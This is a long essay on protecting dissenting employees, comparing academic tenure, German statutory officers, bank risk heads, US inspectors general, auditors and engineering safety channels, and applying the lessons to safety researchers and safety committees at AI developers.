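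Most of these layoffs probably had nothing to do with dissent. But layoffs are a convenient way to remove a dissenter, because the university does not have to make an accusation that the professor could disprove. In 2022, Emporia State University used the Kansas policy to dismiss about thirty people, including a professor who had criticised the plan to suspend tenure. FIRE (2023) counts that dismissal as punishment for speech. The timing is suspicious, but the university cut so many jobs that it might have cut this one anyway.

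The closest parallel at an AI developer is closing a safety team, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team. A clause that only restricts dismissal for misconduct would not cover this.

### Rules changed from above

Wisconsin protected tenure by state law until 2015, when Governor Scott Walker signed a budget that removed this protection and left tenure policy to the university system's regents. The governor appoints 16 of the 18 regents. Other states followed with milder changes.

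| State | Main change to tenure at public universities |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 2015 | Regents set tenure policy and may lay off tenured professors when they cut or modify programmes |
| Florida, 2022 | Regular reviews of tenured professors |
| Texas, 2023 | Wider grounds for dismissal, including "professional incompetence" and "moral turpitude" |
| Indiana, 2024 | Reviews every five years, which consider whether a professor has fostered "intellectual diversity" |
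| Ohio and Kentucky, 2025 | Reviews of tenured professors |
| South Dakota, December 2025 | Regents adopted reviews of tenured professors |

As of January 2026, no state had abolished tenure completely. *Tenure Under Threat* cites a study in which Barrett Taylor and Kimberly Watts counted 13 proposed bans between 2012 and 2022, among 3,000 bills that dealt with faculty or tenure. Texas legislators also first proposed a ban before settling for a weaker law.

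The AAUP objects to reviews of tenured professors only when their purpose is dismissal. Times Higher Education's *Tenure threatened in US more by universities than politicians* reports that 58% of institutions had such reviews before most of these laws took effect, up from 46% in 2000. But only 27% of four-year institutions with tenure had a review that could end in termination. When a review can end that way, tenure becomes closer to a renewable contract, and a professor who has annoyed the administration risks dismissal at the next review.

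The Texas law's grounds for dismissal are vague, as its critics complain, though the state's guidelines already used the same phrases in the 1960s. Who applies these phrases probably matters more than the wording. A faculty committee that has to explain its verdict will tend to interpret "incompetence" more narrowly than a university president under pressure from the governor.

An AI developer's board could weaken a staff policy in the same way, unless the protection is part of each researcher's contract and the company needs the researcher's consent to change it.

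### Punishment that leaves the job intact

Tenure protects academics from dismissal much more than from punishment in general. In the James G. Martin Center's breakdown of sanction attempts, targeted faculty with tenure were about 70% less likely to lose their jobs than those on fixed terms (16% against 53%), but only about 23% less likely to be sanctioned at all (59% against 77%). FIRE counts an investigation as a sanction, so some of these cases were fairly mild. Howell found that tenured targets were twice as likely as untenured ones to be demoted (7.5% against 3.8%). Perhaps universities demote people they cannot easily dismiss, though adjuncts also have very little rank to lose.

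A tenured professor can be suspended for longer than many short-term contracts last. The University of Texas Rio Grande Valley kept one off campus for 16 months without a hearing, according to FIRE's *Texas university keeps professor on suspension for over a year*. Florida Atlantic University put two tenured professors on paid leave after Charlie Kirk's death and let them return two months later. It also put their untenured colleague Kate Polak on leave, and she did not get her job back. Tenure helped the two professors keep their jobs, but it did not spare them the investigation.

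A university can also stop a professor from teaching. During disputes over the war in Gaza, Hobart and William Smith Colleges removed the political theorist Jodi Dean from the classroom over an essay, and Indiana University barred the political scientist Abdulkader Sinno from teaching after a disagreement about a room booking for a student group's event. Das Acevedo points out that neither lost wages. A court that measures harm by lost salary might find little to compensate, even though teaching is a large part of why many people become professors.

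Other penalties fall on status or money for research. The University of Washington took an endowed chair from a professor who had signed a letter criticising Israel. Documented cases of a university closing a dissenter's laboratory are harder to find, partly because FIRE's cases come mostly from subjects that have no laboratories. Law, political science and history had the most, while engineering and the biological sciences each had fewer than 25 in 23 years. (The well-known disputes of Nancy Olivieri and Betty Dong over drug research turned largely on agreements with companies.)

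Universities do not always apply their rules evenly. *Tenure Under Threat* compares two cases at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. In 2016 the law professor Glenn Reynolds suggested on Twitter that drivers run down protesters who were blocking traffic. The university criticised the tweet but did not punish him. In 2025 it suspended the anthropologist Tamar Shirinian for insulting Kirk and his widow after his death. Reynolds's tweet was arguably worse, since it appeared to endorse violence. But the university may have changed its leaders or its policy in the nine years between the two decisions.

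When tenure fails to protect professors, their colleagues often don't publicly support them either. In a 2025 FIRE survey, which 209 of the 635 people invited from its database completed, only 40% of the liberals and 19% of the conservatives reported public support from university colleagues. A professor whose views are unpopular on campus therefore has the least help when the administration acts.

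The equivalent at an AI developer is to keep paying a safety researcher but withdraw their computing time or their access to unreleased models.

### The complaint that tenure protects too much

Many politicians think tenure fails because it is too strong. In 2025 the governor of Arkansas, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, promised that universities would be able to dismiss any professor, "tenured or not", who spent class time indoctrinating students (*The Law of Tenure in the Era of Trump*). Others say tenure encourages laziness and misconduct and protects people who deserve to be dismissed. Universities make the more practical objection that if students stop enrolling in a subject, a university that cannot lay off its professors has to take the money for their salaries from somewhere else.

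Das Acevedo has collected the most thorough evidence on dismissals for cause. *The War on Tenure* (Das Acevedo, 2023) examined a new dataset of tenured professors who had lost their jobs and found that universities overwhelmingly accused them of serious and familiar kinds of wrongdoing. Her later book lists the usual ones as faked or plagiarised research, sexual misconduct and workplace bullying. She concludes that cause for dismissal is "difficult but not impossible to find", as it should be. She also argues that tenure does not make public universities powerless, since most of the dismissals took place at public institutions. This argument is weaker, because public universities employ most tenured professors.

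It is less certain how often universities dismiss tenured professors. An old and often-repeated estimate is about 50 dismissals for cause a year, which would be roughly one tenured professor in 6,000. So low a rate doesn't settle whether tenure protects bad professors, as critics can argue, or whether few professors do anything that deserves dismissal, as defenders can reply. It leaves out people who resign when they see a dismissal coming, and nobody knows how many professors universities would dismiss if they were free to.

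Das Acevedo's dataset also relies on the reasons universities gave for dismissals, which limits its use for studying retaliation. In 2022 Princeton dismissed Joshua Katz, a tenured classicist it had already suspended for a year over a relationship with a student in the 2000s. It reopened the matter after he published an essay in 2020 attacking anti-racism proposals on campus, and said it had learned that he had misled the first investigation. His supporters called this a pretext. Princeton said that the essay had nothing to do with it and that a former student's new complaint had prompted the second inquiry. A dataset based on stated reasons would classify this dismissal as misconduct, whichever side was right.

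## Officers inside companies who are protected from dismissal

Many private companies in Europe already employ officers who are paid to object to what management does and whom the law makes hard to dismiss. These companies are a closer comparison for an AI developer, which could object that universities are a poor model because a business has to reorganise quickly and cannot promise anyone a job for life. Unlike tenure, the officers' protection comes with a particular post. It starts on appointment, without years of probation, and usually ends when the officer leaves the post or soon afterwards.

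### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires a company to appoint a data protection officer if its core business involves monitoring people on a large scale or processing a lot of sensitive data, such as health records. The officer checks whether the company obeys data protection law and follows its own data protection policies. A safety researcher with a similar remit could object to breaches of the developer's own safety policy.

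Article 38(3) forbids the company from dismissing or penalising the officer "for performing" these tasks. In *Leistritz* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union read this ban as covering any decision that ends the officer's duties, disadvantages the officer or amounts to a penalty, provided the decision relates to the officer's tasks. An officer could therefore, in principle, challenge a punitive budget cut.

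It is hard for the officer to show that the company acted because of those tasks. An officer who loses the post in a reorganisation is in much the same position as a Californian who alleges retaliation.

German law largely removes this difficulty. If the law requires a company to have a data protection officer, the company may end that officer's employment only with "just cause" to terminate without notice, even if the dismissal has nothing to do with data protection. The officer only has to show that she held such a post. The company must then prove facts so serious that nobody could reasonably expect it to keep her even until her notice period ends. It must also dismiss her within two weeks of learning those facts. The protection lasts for a year after she stops being the officer.

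In the *Leistritz* case, a German company hired a woman, called LH in the judgment, as head of legal affairs on 15 January 2018 and made her data protection officer two weeks later. On 13 July it gave her notice because it was outsourcing both kinds of work. Germany's general law on unfair dismissal did not yet cover her, because she was two days short of six months in the job. The German courts nevertheless held that the restructuring was not just cause for dismissing her, and LH did not have to show that she had ever objected to anything.

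Leistritz appealed, and Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the EU court whether a country may protect these officers more strictly than the GDPR does. The EU court answered that a country may, as long as a company can still dismiss an officer who no longer has the professional qualities for the job or does not do it as the GDPR requires. The German court then rejected Leistritz's appeal. Under German law, a dismissal that breaks the rule is void, so the officer is still employed.

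The German rule therefore covers the gap that universities use when they close a department and that an AI developer could use by closing a safety team. It also places some burden on honest companies. Leistritz may have had a good reason to outsource the work. A minority of German legal scholars complained that such strong protection puts economic pressure on companies to keep an officer for the long term.

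If Ines had the German protection when her employer found the test log on her laptop, the company would have to prove that copying one file made it unreasonable to employ her for even a few more weeks. The company seems unlikely to succeed, though it probably would if she had sent the model itself to a competitor. The two-week limit would also stop a manager who noted the breach in March from using it to dismiss her in June, after her next objection.

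A protected officer has to give up some power in return. At the chip manufacturer X-FAB Dresden, one employee was both data protection officer and chair of the works council, which represents the staff. X-FAB removed him as data protection officer, arguing that the two roles conflicted. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an officer has a conflict if their other duties include deciding why and how the company processes personal data. It again allowed Germany to require just cause, this time for removal from the post (SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR*). Germany's Federal Labour Court later found that the conflict was just cause. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should not give a protected post to someone who decides whether to release the models they test.

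The GDPR also requires the officer to cooperate with an outside body, the data protection regulator, and to act as its contact point, while remaining bound by secrecy. It is still disputed whether OpenAI had a comparable rule for Tomek Korbak's contact with METR.

A regulator can fine a company that breaks Article 38 up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an AI developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1 billion. Evidence on how well the system works is limited. In 2023, 25 European regulators surveyed data protection officers and their employers and received more than 17,000 replies. Most of the officers said they had the skills they needed and received no instructions on how to do their job, but the regulators also found officers who lacked resources or independence. Respondents had reason to describe their situation favorably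 because they were answering a regulator. No study seems to have tested whether German officers, who have stronger protection, object more often than officers elsewhere.

### German environmental and hazardous-incident officers

German industry has had a similar rule for longer. The Federal Immission Control Act (*Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz*, 1974) regulates pollution from industrial plants. Operators of certain plants must appoint an immission control officer, who advises them on emissions. Some must also appoint a hazardous-incident officer, who advises on preventing accidents such as a release of toxic gas and must report dangerous faults to the operator without delay. Of all the officers described here, the hazardous-incident officer is probably the closest to a safety researcher, since both look for rare disasters that their own employer might cause.

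Section 58 of the act forbids the operator from disadvantaging an immission control officer for doing the job. As with data protection officers, the operator may dismiss the officer only for reasons that would justify termination without notice, and this protection lasts for a year after the officer leaves the post. Section 58d extends the same protection to hazardous-incident officers (Lexmea, *Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz*). Waste officers also have it, according to the Bayerisches Landesamt für Umwelt's *Betriebsbeauftragte* (2022).

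Without the year of continued protection, a company could easily get around the rule by removing the officer's title and dismissing them the next day as an ordinary employee.

The officer also has a right to be heard. If the officer and the plant manager cannot agree on an important matter, the officer can take it to top management, which may reject the officer's proposal but must explain why. The operator must also ask for the officer's opinion before it makes relevant investment decisions or introduces new processes, early enough to take the opinion into account. These rights do not let the officer stop anything, but they make it harder for managers to claim afterwards that nobody told them.

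Two cases about waste officers show that an employer can sideline an officer more easily than dismiss one. In 2009 the Federal Labour Court, or Bundesarbeitsgericht, rejected an appeal by a waste-disposal company that had dismissed its waste officer during his first six months. The officer relied on special protection that he already had at that stage, whereas an academic can wait seven years for tenure. In the second case, an employer had taken away the post of waste officer. The Bundesarbeitsgericht (2023) treated this as the employer's own decision but held that the lower court should have checked whether it was fair.

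Because protection begins immediately, the company also has a reason to choose its officer carefully, and a cynical company might choose someone who never makes trouble. The German rules require qualifications, which guards against incompetence, but no test can screen out timid candidates. The rules also protect very few people. A chemist who notices the same leak as the plant's protected officer has only the ordinary rights of a German employee.

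### Heads of risk at banks

After the financial crisis of 2008, the EU gave some protection to the people who tell banks they are taking too much risk. Article 76 of its 2013 Capital Requirements Directive bars a bank from removing its head of risk management without prior approval from its management body "in its supervisory function". In Germany that is the supervisory board, and in countries with a single board it is the non-executive directors. A 2024 amendment extended the rule to heads of compliance and internal audit.

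This protection is weaker than the German rules because it does not specify which causes justify dismissal. If the directors agree with the chief executive, the company can dismiss the head of risk for almost any reason that ordinary employment law allows.

Paul Moore's case predates the rule but is a good test of it. Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, then one of Britain's largest banks. By his account, he told the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in 2004. Moore brought a whistleblowing claim and settled it the following year, agreeing to keep quiet. HBOS had to be rescued in 2008, which cost taxpayers about £20 billion.

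Moore went public in February 2009 with evidence to a parliamentary committee. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the financial regulator, denied the allegations and resigned the next day. HBOS said that the accounting firm KPMG had investigated Moore's claims in 2005 and found no merit in them. KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so its independence was open to question.

The collapse does not prove that HBOS dismissed Moore for his warnings, or show that he foresaw exactly what would go wrong. The bank's heaviest losses came from corporate and overseas lending, while much of Moore's work concerned sales to ordinary customers. But in 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking found that the risk function at HBOS had low status compared with the divisions it was supposed to control, which fits Moore's account.

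The later EU rule might not have saved Moore's job. The 2013 version might not have covered him, since he was responsible for regulatory risk and not for all of the bank's risks. If it had, Crosby would have needed the non-executive directors' approval to dismiss him, but they might well have given it. They had overseen the same rapid growth, and the bank relied on KPMG's findings even after Moore complained. Requiring board approval helps most when the directors are less committed to the chief executive's plans than the executives are. It would add little protection at an AI developer whose directors want to release the model as much as management does.

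Some research suggests that banks with strong risk officers perform better. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength of risk management at large US bank holding companies, based partly on whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. A 2012 study by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid also found better results at banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive.

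These studies measured risk officers' standing within their banks, not their protection from dismissal. Cautious banks may also be more likely to pay their risk officers well, so caution could explain both the pay and the smaller losses. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to control for such differences statistically, but it is hard to control for all of them.

Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin had a less encouraging result in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), which found that, among 157 US banks, those that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, risky derivatives. One of their explanations is that other managers became less careful once an expert was in charge of risk. The results are compatible if appointing a risk officer does little by itself and the officer's authority matters more. An AI developer that appointed a protected safety officer and then ignored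 them could end up taking more risks than before.

### The inspectors general dismissed in January 2025

US law also protects inspectors general, who investigate fraud, waste and misconduct in federal agencies. The president can remove them, but must notify Congress 30 days in advance and give "detailed and case-specific reasons".

On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Donald Trump removed about 17 federal inspectors general. They received two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities", and their agencies cut off their access to buildings and computers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Eight sued.

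That September, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate the fired watchdogs, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). Because Trump could have notified Congress and removed them again 30 days later, she did not think they had suffered the irreparable harm needed for reinstatement. She postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided a related case. By late July 2026, the court had granted no relief, and the two sides were still preparing to ask for a ruling on the rest of the lawsuit.

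Meanwhile, the Senate had begun to confirm replacements. The new inspector general for the Department of Veterans Affairs had been a senior adviser to the secretary whose department she would now investigate.

The law failed partly because it regulated how the president removed inspectors general but did not limit his reasons. A judge who enforces the notice period can only give the officer another month in the job. Under the German rule, by contrast, a company that lacks just cause cannot make the dismissal valid by improving its paperwork. An AI developer's promise to "consult the board" or "give written reasons" before dismissing a safety researcher would have the same weakness as the inspectors' notice period.

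### Removal protection at the Supreme Court

The related case was about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress had allowed presidents to remove its commissioners only for cause, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. Trump removed the commissioner Rebecca Slaughter anyway. On 29 June 2026 the court ruled for Trump, six to three, and overruled the 1935 decision (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove at will anyone who wields it at the head of such an agency. The dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice.

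On the same day, the court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, stay in office while her case continues. Trump had tried to remove her over allegations, not yet tested in court, that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The justices ruled five to four that the bank's governors can keep their for-cause protection because the bank has a distinct history.

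The Cook ruling is useful to anyone drafting a contract because the two sides disagreed about what "for cause" meant, and the law does not define it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the government said it covered any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. Cook argued for a short list of grounds such as inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. The court found the government's definition too broad and Cook's too narrow, but did not set an exact boundary. Whether misconduct counts will depend partly on how serious it is and how closely it relates to the job. Cook must also have notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, though perhaps only in writing. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that forcing her out before the case was decided "would turn for-cause protection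 into little more than at-will employment", as quoted by Ballotpedia.

Protection for lower-ranking federal employees is less clear. Maurene Comey had been a federal prosecutor for nearly ten years when the Justice Department dismissed her by email in July 2025, citing the president's constitutional powers. She says it did so because her father, the former FBI director James Comey, is an opponent of Trump. Under civil service law, the department could remove her only for a cause that would "promote the efficiency of the service", and only after notice and a chance to respond (Furman, 2026, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*). In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled that such dismissals violate that law and the separation of powers (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*), but higher courts could still disagree.

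None of these rulings limits what a private company can promise, because they concern how far Congress may restrict the president. The Constitution gives a chief executive no comparable power over staff. An AI developer's board could still adopt the removal protections for safety teams that *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) modelled on the FTC and the Federal Reserve. But a chief executive who answers for the whole company may object to subordinates he cannot remove, an argument similar to the majority's about the FTC. That objection is weaker when the subordinates only test and report than when they can block a release.

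### What the stronger protections have in common

| Officer | When the employer may remove the officer | Who can enforce the rule | Effect of an unlawful removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer, GDPR alone | For reasons unrelated to performing the role | Courts and data protection regulators | Varies between countries |
| Data protection officer, Germany | Just cause | Labour courts, plus regulators for GDPR breaches | Dismissal is void |
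| Hazardous-incident officer, Germany | Dismissal from the company only with just cause | Labour courts | Dismissal is void |
| Head of risk, EU bank | With the supervisory board's approval | The board, and bank regulators | The rule itself does not guarantee reinstatement |
| US inspector general | For any reason, after notice and an explanation to Congress | Courts | No relief by July 2026 |
| Federal Reserve governor | For cause, after notice and a hearing | Courts | Governor may stay in office during the case |

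The German rules are the strongest of those that apply to private companies. They attach to a defined role, so a court can tell who is protected and what that person is supposed to do. The pollution act, reproduced in the Umweltbundesamt's *Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz*, both entitles and obliges the immission control officer to press for cleaner processes, so a manager cannot easily call the officer disloyal for doing so. The grounds for dismissal are also narrow, and a court decides whether the employer has met them.

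An AI developer could write most of this into a contract. The contract could define the role and the causes for dismissal, and let an arbitrator order reinstatement. But it could not create a regulator with the power to fine the developer, and the developer could refuse to offer the same terms to the next person it hired. German companies do not have that choice, because the law requires them to appoint an officer.

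A company can tolerate one data protection officer whom it cannot easily dismiss, but a developer with 200 safety researchers would be less willing to give all of them the same protection. If it protected only the head of safety, Ines would still be an at-will employee. She could take her evidence to the head of safety, but she would have to trust that person to act on it.

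## Reporting lines that go around management

Ines would not have to trust the head of safety if an independent reporting line let her take her evidence to the board herself. Companies sometimes call a hotline or a committee independent when it isn't. To tell whether it is, it helps to ask who appoints the people who report, who can remove them, who sets their budget, and who receives the report.

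Suppose Ines's company sets up a safety review office that reports to the board, but the head of research chooses the office's members, can move them to other teams at any time, and decides how much computing time they get. If a member tells the board about the falsified test, the head of research could move them to a product team before the next board meeting, and their successor would probably write milder reports. An office with protected staff and its own money would be no better if its reports had to go to the head of research first.

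### Internal auditors

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, from expense claims to computer security. Their profession has defined the independent reporting line in more detail than most. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board should authorise the chief auditor's appointment and removal, approve the audit budget and receive reports directly, usually through its audit committee. It should also meet the chief auditor regularly without executives present.

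The standards themselves leave gaps in this independence. The chief auditor usually answers to an executive on day-to-day matters, and the board only gives "input" on the chief auditor's pay and performance review. A board and its chief auditor can agree to drop one of these conditions if they record why and what will replace it. The standards are also professional rules, not law.

Most companies follow the main rule. *Internal Audit Function* (Morrison, 2026) reports that most chief auditors in a survey of 373 audit leaders, mainly in the United States, have a direct line to the board. *Ethics and Pressure* (Rittenberg) analyses a larger 2015 survey of 14,518 people in 166 countries. About 72% of chief auditors reported to the board or its audit committee, and 65% said the board had the final say on their appointment, but the board was responsible for judging their performance in only 49%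 of cases.

In the same survey, about 23% of respondents said someone had ever directed them to suppress or significantly change a valid finding, and another 11% preferred not to answer. Among chief auditors, who are the most likely to have a direct line to the board, 29% said this had happened to them. In an earlier study of about 500 North American chief auditors by Rittenberg and Patricia Miller, nearly 55% said someone had told them to omit or modify an important finding, and 49% said someone had told them to stay out of high-risk areas (Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015)).

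The two studies used different questions and samples, which may explain why their results differ. Neither shows whether reporting to the board reduces pressure, because neither compared otherwise similar auditors with and without a reporting line to it. Some of the pressure may have been legitimate. Rittenberg points out that managers and auditors sometimes honestly disagree about the facts. But when a smaller group of auditors explained why they had been pressured, at least 70% said the finding would have reflected badly on important managers.

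A reporting line to the board doesn't help if the board doesn't want to know about problems. Chief auditors who had come under pressure most often named the chief executive as a source (38%), but 12% named the board of directors and 6% the audit committee, both of which should protect them.

Among auditors who stood their ground, 33% reported being excluded from meetings and 18% reported losing opportunities, while only about 1% reported a demotion and about 1% a pay cut. The survey probably understates the harshest penalties, because people who had lost their jobs as auditors may not have answered it. Even so, a rule about who can remove the auditor would not prevent most of the retaliation that auditors reported.

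Management can also use auditors against other employees. In the North American study, nearly 32% of chief auditors said they had been ordered to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone. An AI developer's auditors would have access to staff emails and file logs, so the board would need to control whom they investigate as well as what they publish.

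### The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The rubber seals in the boosters stiffened in the cold, and the forecast was far colder than for any previous launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failed seal could kill the crew.

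Thiokol first recommended delaying the launch until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C). NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers broke off the call to talk among themselves. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation without asking the engineers to agree. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so a manager in Utah signed instead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

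Thiokol's managers appointed the engineers, could remove them and controlled their budget. Boisjoly and McDonald objected anyway, so fear for their jobs does not explain the failure. Their objection reached NASA's booster managers, who were under pressure to keep to the schedule and did not pass it on. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final launch decision had never heard of the objection. A reporting line therefore has to end with someone who can stop the launch.

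McDonald told the commission about the argument, and Thiokol demoted him. In response, members of Congress threatened in a resolution to bar the company from future NASA contracts. Thiokol relented and put McDonald in charge of redesigning the booster joints. Boisjoly, who also testified, said that the company cut him off from NASA and that colleagues shunned him. He went on leave that summer and did not return.

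McDonald's rescue would be hard to repeat. He had national attention after a disaster, and his employer needed NASA's business. A safety researcher who delays a dangerous model has no disaster to point to, so Congress would be much less likely to notice if the company then demoted them.

### NASA's separate technical authority

In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, again killing seven people. Foam had struck its wing during launch, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The accident investigators recommended that NASA create a technical authority, a group of engineers who would control the safety requirements and approve any exception to them. Headquarters would fund the group, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

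NASA adopted a version of this. Engineers and safety specialists with technical authority work alongside each project, but their funding comes from outside its budget and they answer to a separate chain of command. If they disagree with the project manager, the dispute goes up both chains and can reach the head of NASA.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because foam might come loose again. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials accepted that this reduced the danger to the crew. The shuttle flew in July and landed safely.

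Griffin knew about the objection when he took the risk and had to answer for the decision, unlike the managers who approved the Challenger launch. One safe landing doesn't prove that he was right. The technical authority did not give engineers the last word on Griffin's launch, and an AI developer might accept a similar arrangement more readily than a veto. If Ines's company had such an arrangement, the chief executive could still release the model after three days of testing, but could not later claim that nobody had objected.

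### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can formally challenge the agency's technical decisions by submitting a "differing professional opinion". Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that try to resolve it, and puts the NRC's procedure in the second group. A panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the opinion. The employee can appeal the decision, and can stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case.

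The NRC's managers appoint the panel, and the decision and the appeal both stay inside the agency, so the procedure does poorly on the four questions. Its main advantage is that any employee can use it without holding a protected post or accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Ines could use such a procedure to argue that two weeks of testing is too short.

Michael Peck, an NRC inspector, used the procedure in 2013 to argue that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California should not run until its owner had shown that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults, as its licence required. The NRC disagreed and rejected his appeal in 2014. Peck may have been wrong, but people who had studied the question gave him a reasoned answer.

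Other employees have avoided the procedure. In 2016 seven NRC engineers, acting as private citizens, used a petition process meant mainly for the public to ask their own agency to make nuclear plants fix an electrical weakness. They may simply have thought a petition would get faster results. But Hastings-Woodhouse writes that fear of retaliation has often deterred government employees from using dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally happened although most agencies forbid it. At-will employees at an AI developer would probably be more afraid, because they lack the considerable job security of civil servants.

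Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar panel for a hypothetical government project to build highly advanced AI, with internal auditors as possible members. A company could copy this fairly cheaply, but it would have to set a deadline for answers, because an answer after the model's release is of little use.

### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some Boeing employees to approve designs and tests on its behalf. They owe the FAA an honest judgement, but Boeing pays them and decides their promotions.

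In 2016 Boeing surveyed these employees, and a congressional committee later published the results. About 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that a flight-control system had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down, and that Boeing had not fully explained the system to the FAA. The survey shows that many of these employees did not feel independent, but it doesn't show that pressure on them caused the crashes.

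Congress passed a reform law in December 2020. It requires the FAA to approve the people Boeing chooses for this work, gives them FAA advisers they can talk to directly, and forbids supervisors to interfere with them. It also set up a panel of experts to examine how well the system worked.

The law had changed who approved the employees' appointment and made it easier for them to reach the FAA, but the panel's February 2024 report found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide whom Boeing lays off first. The panel also found that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that left fewer opportunities for interference. Some of the employees still doubted that the company's internal reporting systems would protect them.

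| Reporting line | Who appoints | Who can remove | Who sets the budget | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief internal auditor, under the profession's standards | Board | Board | Board | Board |
| Thiokol's engineers, 1986 | Thiokol's managers | Thiokol's managers | Thiokol's managers | Thiokol's managers and NASA's booster managers |
| NASA's technical authority | Officials outside the project | Officials outside the project | Officials outside the project | Separate chain up to NASA's head |
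| NRC panel on a differing opinion | NRC managers | NRC managers | NRC | Senior NRC managers |
| Boeing's certification staff since 2020 | Boeing, with FAA approval | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing and the FAA |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, 2024 | Chief executive, after consulting the board | No stated protection | No separate fund | OpenAI's leadership, which the board can overrule |

### Safety committees at AI developers

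AI developers describe their reporting lines in their safety frameworks, the policies that explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. They graded the companies' written promises, not their conduct. Companies revise their frameworks often, so some scores may be out of date.

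OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews reports on how dangerous a model is and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and can do so without the group. The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board, can demand information from the leadership, and the board can reverse the leadership's decisions. The chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on this committee until September 2024. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit that controls the company, and its chairman, Zico Kolter, did not join the company's own board.

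The committee is a fairly independent recipient of reports, and Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for it. The advisory group is much less independent. Caputo, who examined it in 2024, found that the chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board, that membership rotated every year, and that nothing protected members from removal. If the team that tests models found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board would then depend for its information on people the chief executive had chosen. A researcher could write to the committee directly. The three dismissed in October 2026 did so, but only after losing their jobs.

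Anthropic relies more on a single official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to train or release models and oversees how the company carries out its safety policy. Staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy to this officer. Anthropic has also promised to protect them from retaliation and to send reports about the officer's own conduct to board members. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the company's main risk reports. The trust is an outside body that elects some of the directors, and its members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

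The person who receives complaints about a release may also have approved it, which is awkward. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job of receiving them to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee and has enough authority to stop a project. But he also has a large stake in the company's success, and a junior researcher might hesitate to tell him that one of his decisions was wrong. It would be better if reports about any release the officer had approved went straight to the board.

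Google DeepMind's framework gave much less detail, mentioning "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. It scored 12% for risk governance as a whole, compared with 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI. Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation and offers a helpline, so DeepMind's staff have some recourse, but the framework doesn't specify who would hear a researcher's complaint about an AI model.

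Stelling and colleagues also scored how well each framework encouraged staff to speak up. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 got 90%, and Microsoft and xAI got 75%. OpenAI got 25%, because its framework referred to a whistleblower policy but did not include a promise not to retaliate. Nearly all the others, including Google DeepMind, scored 10% or less.

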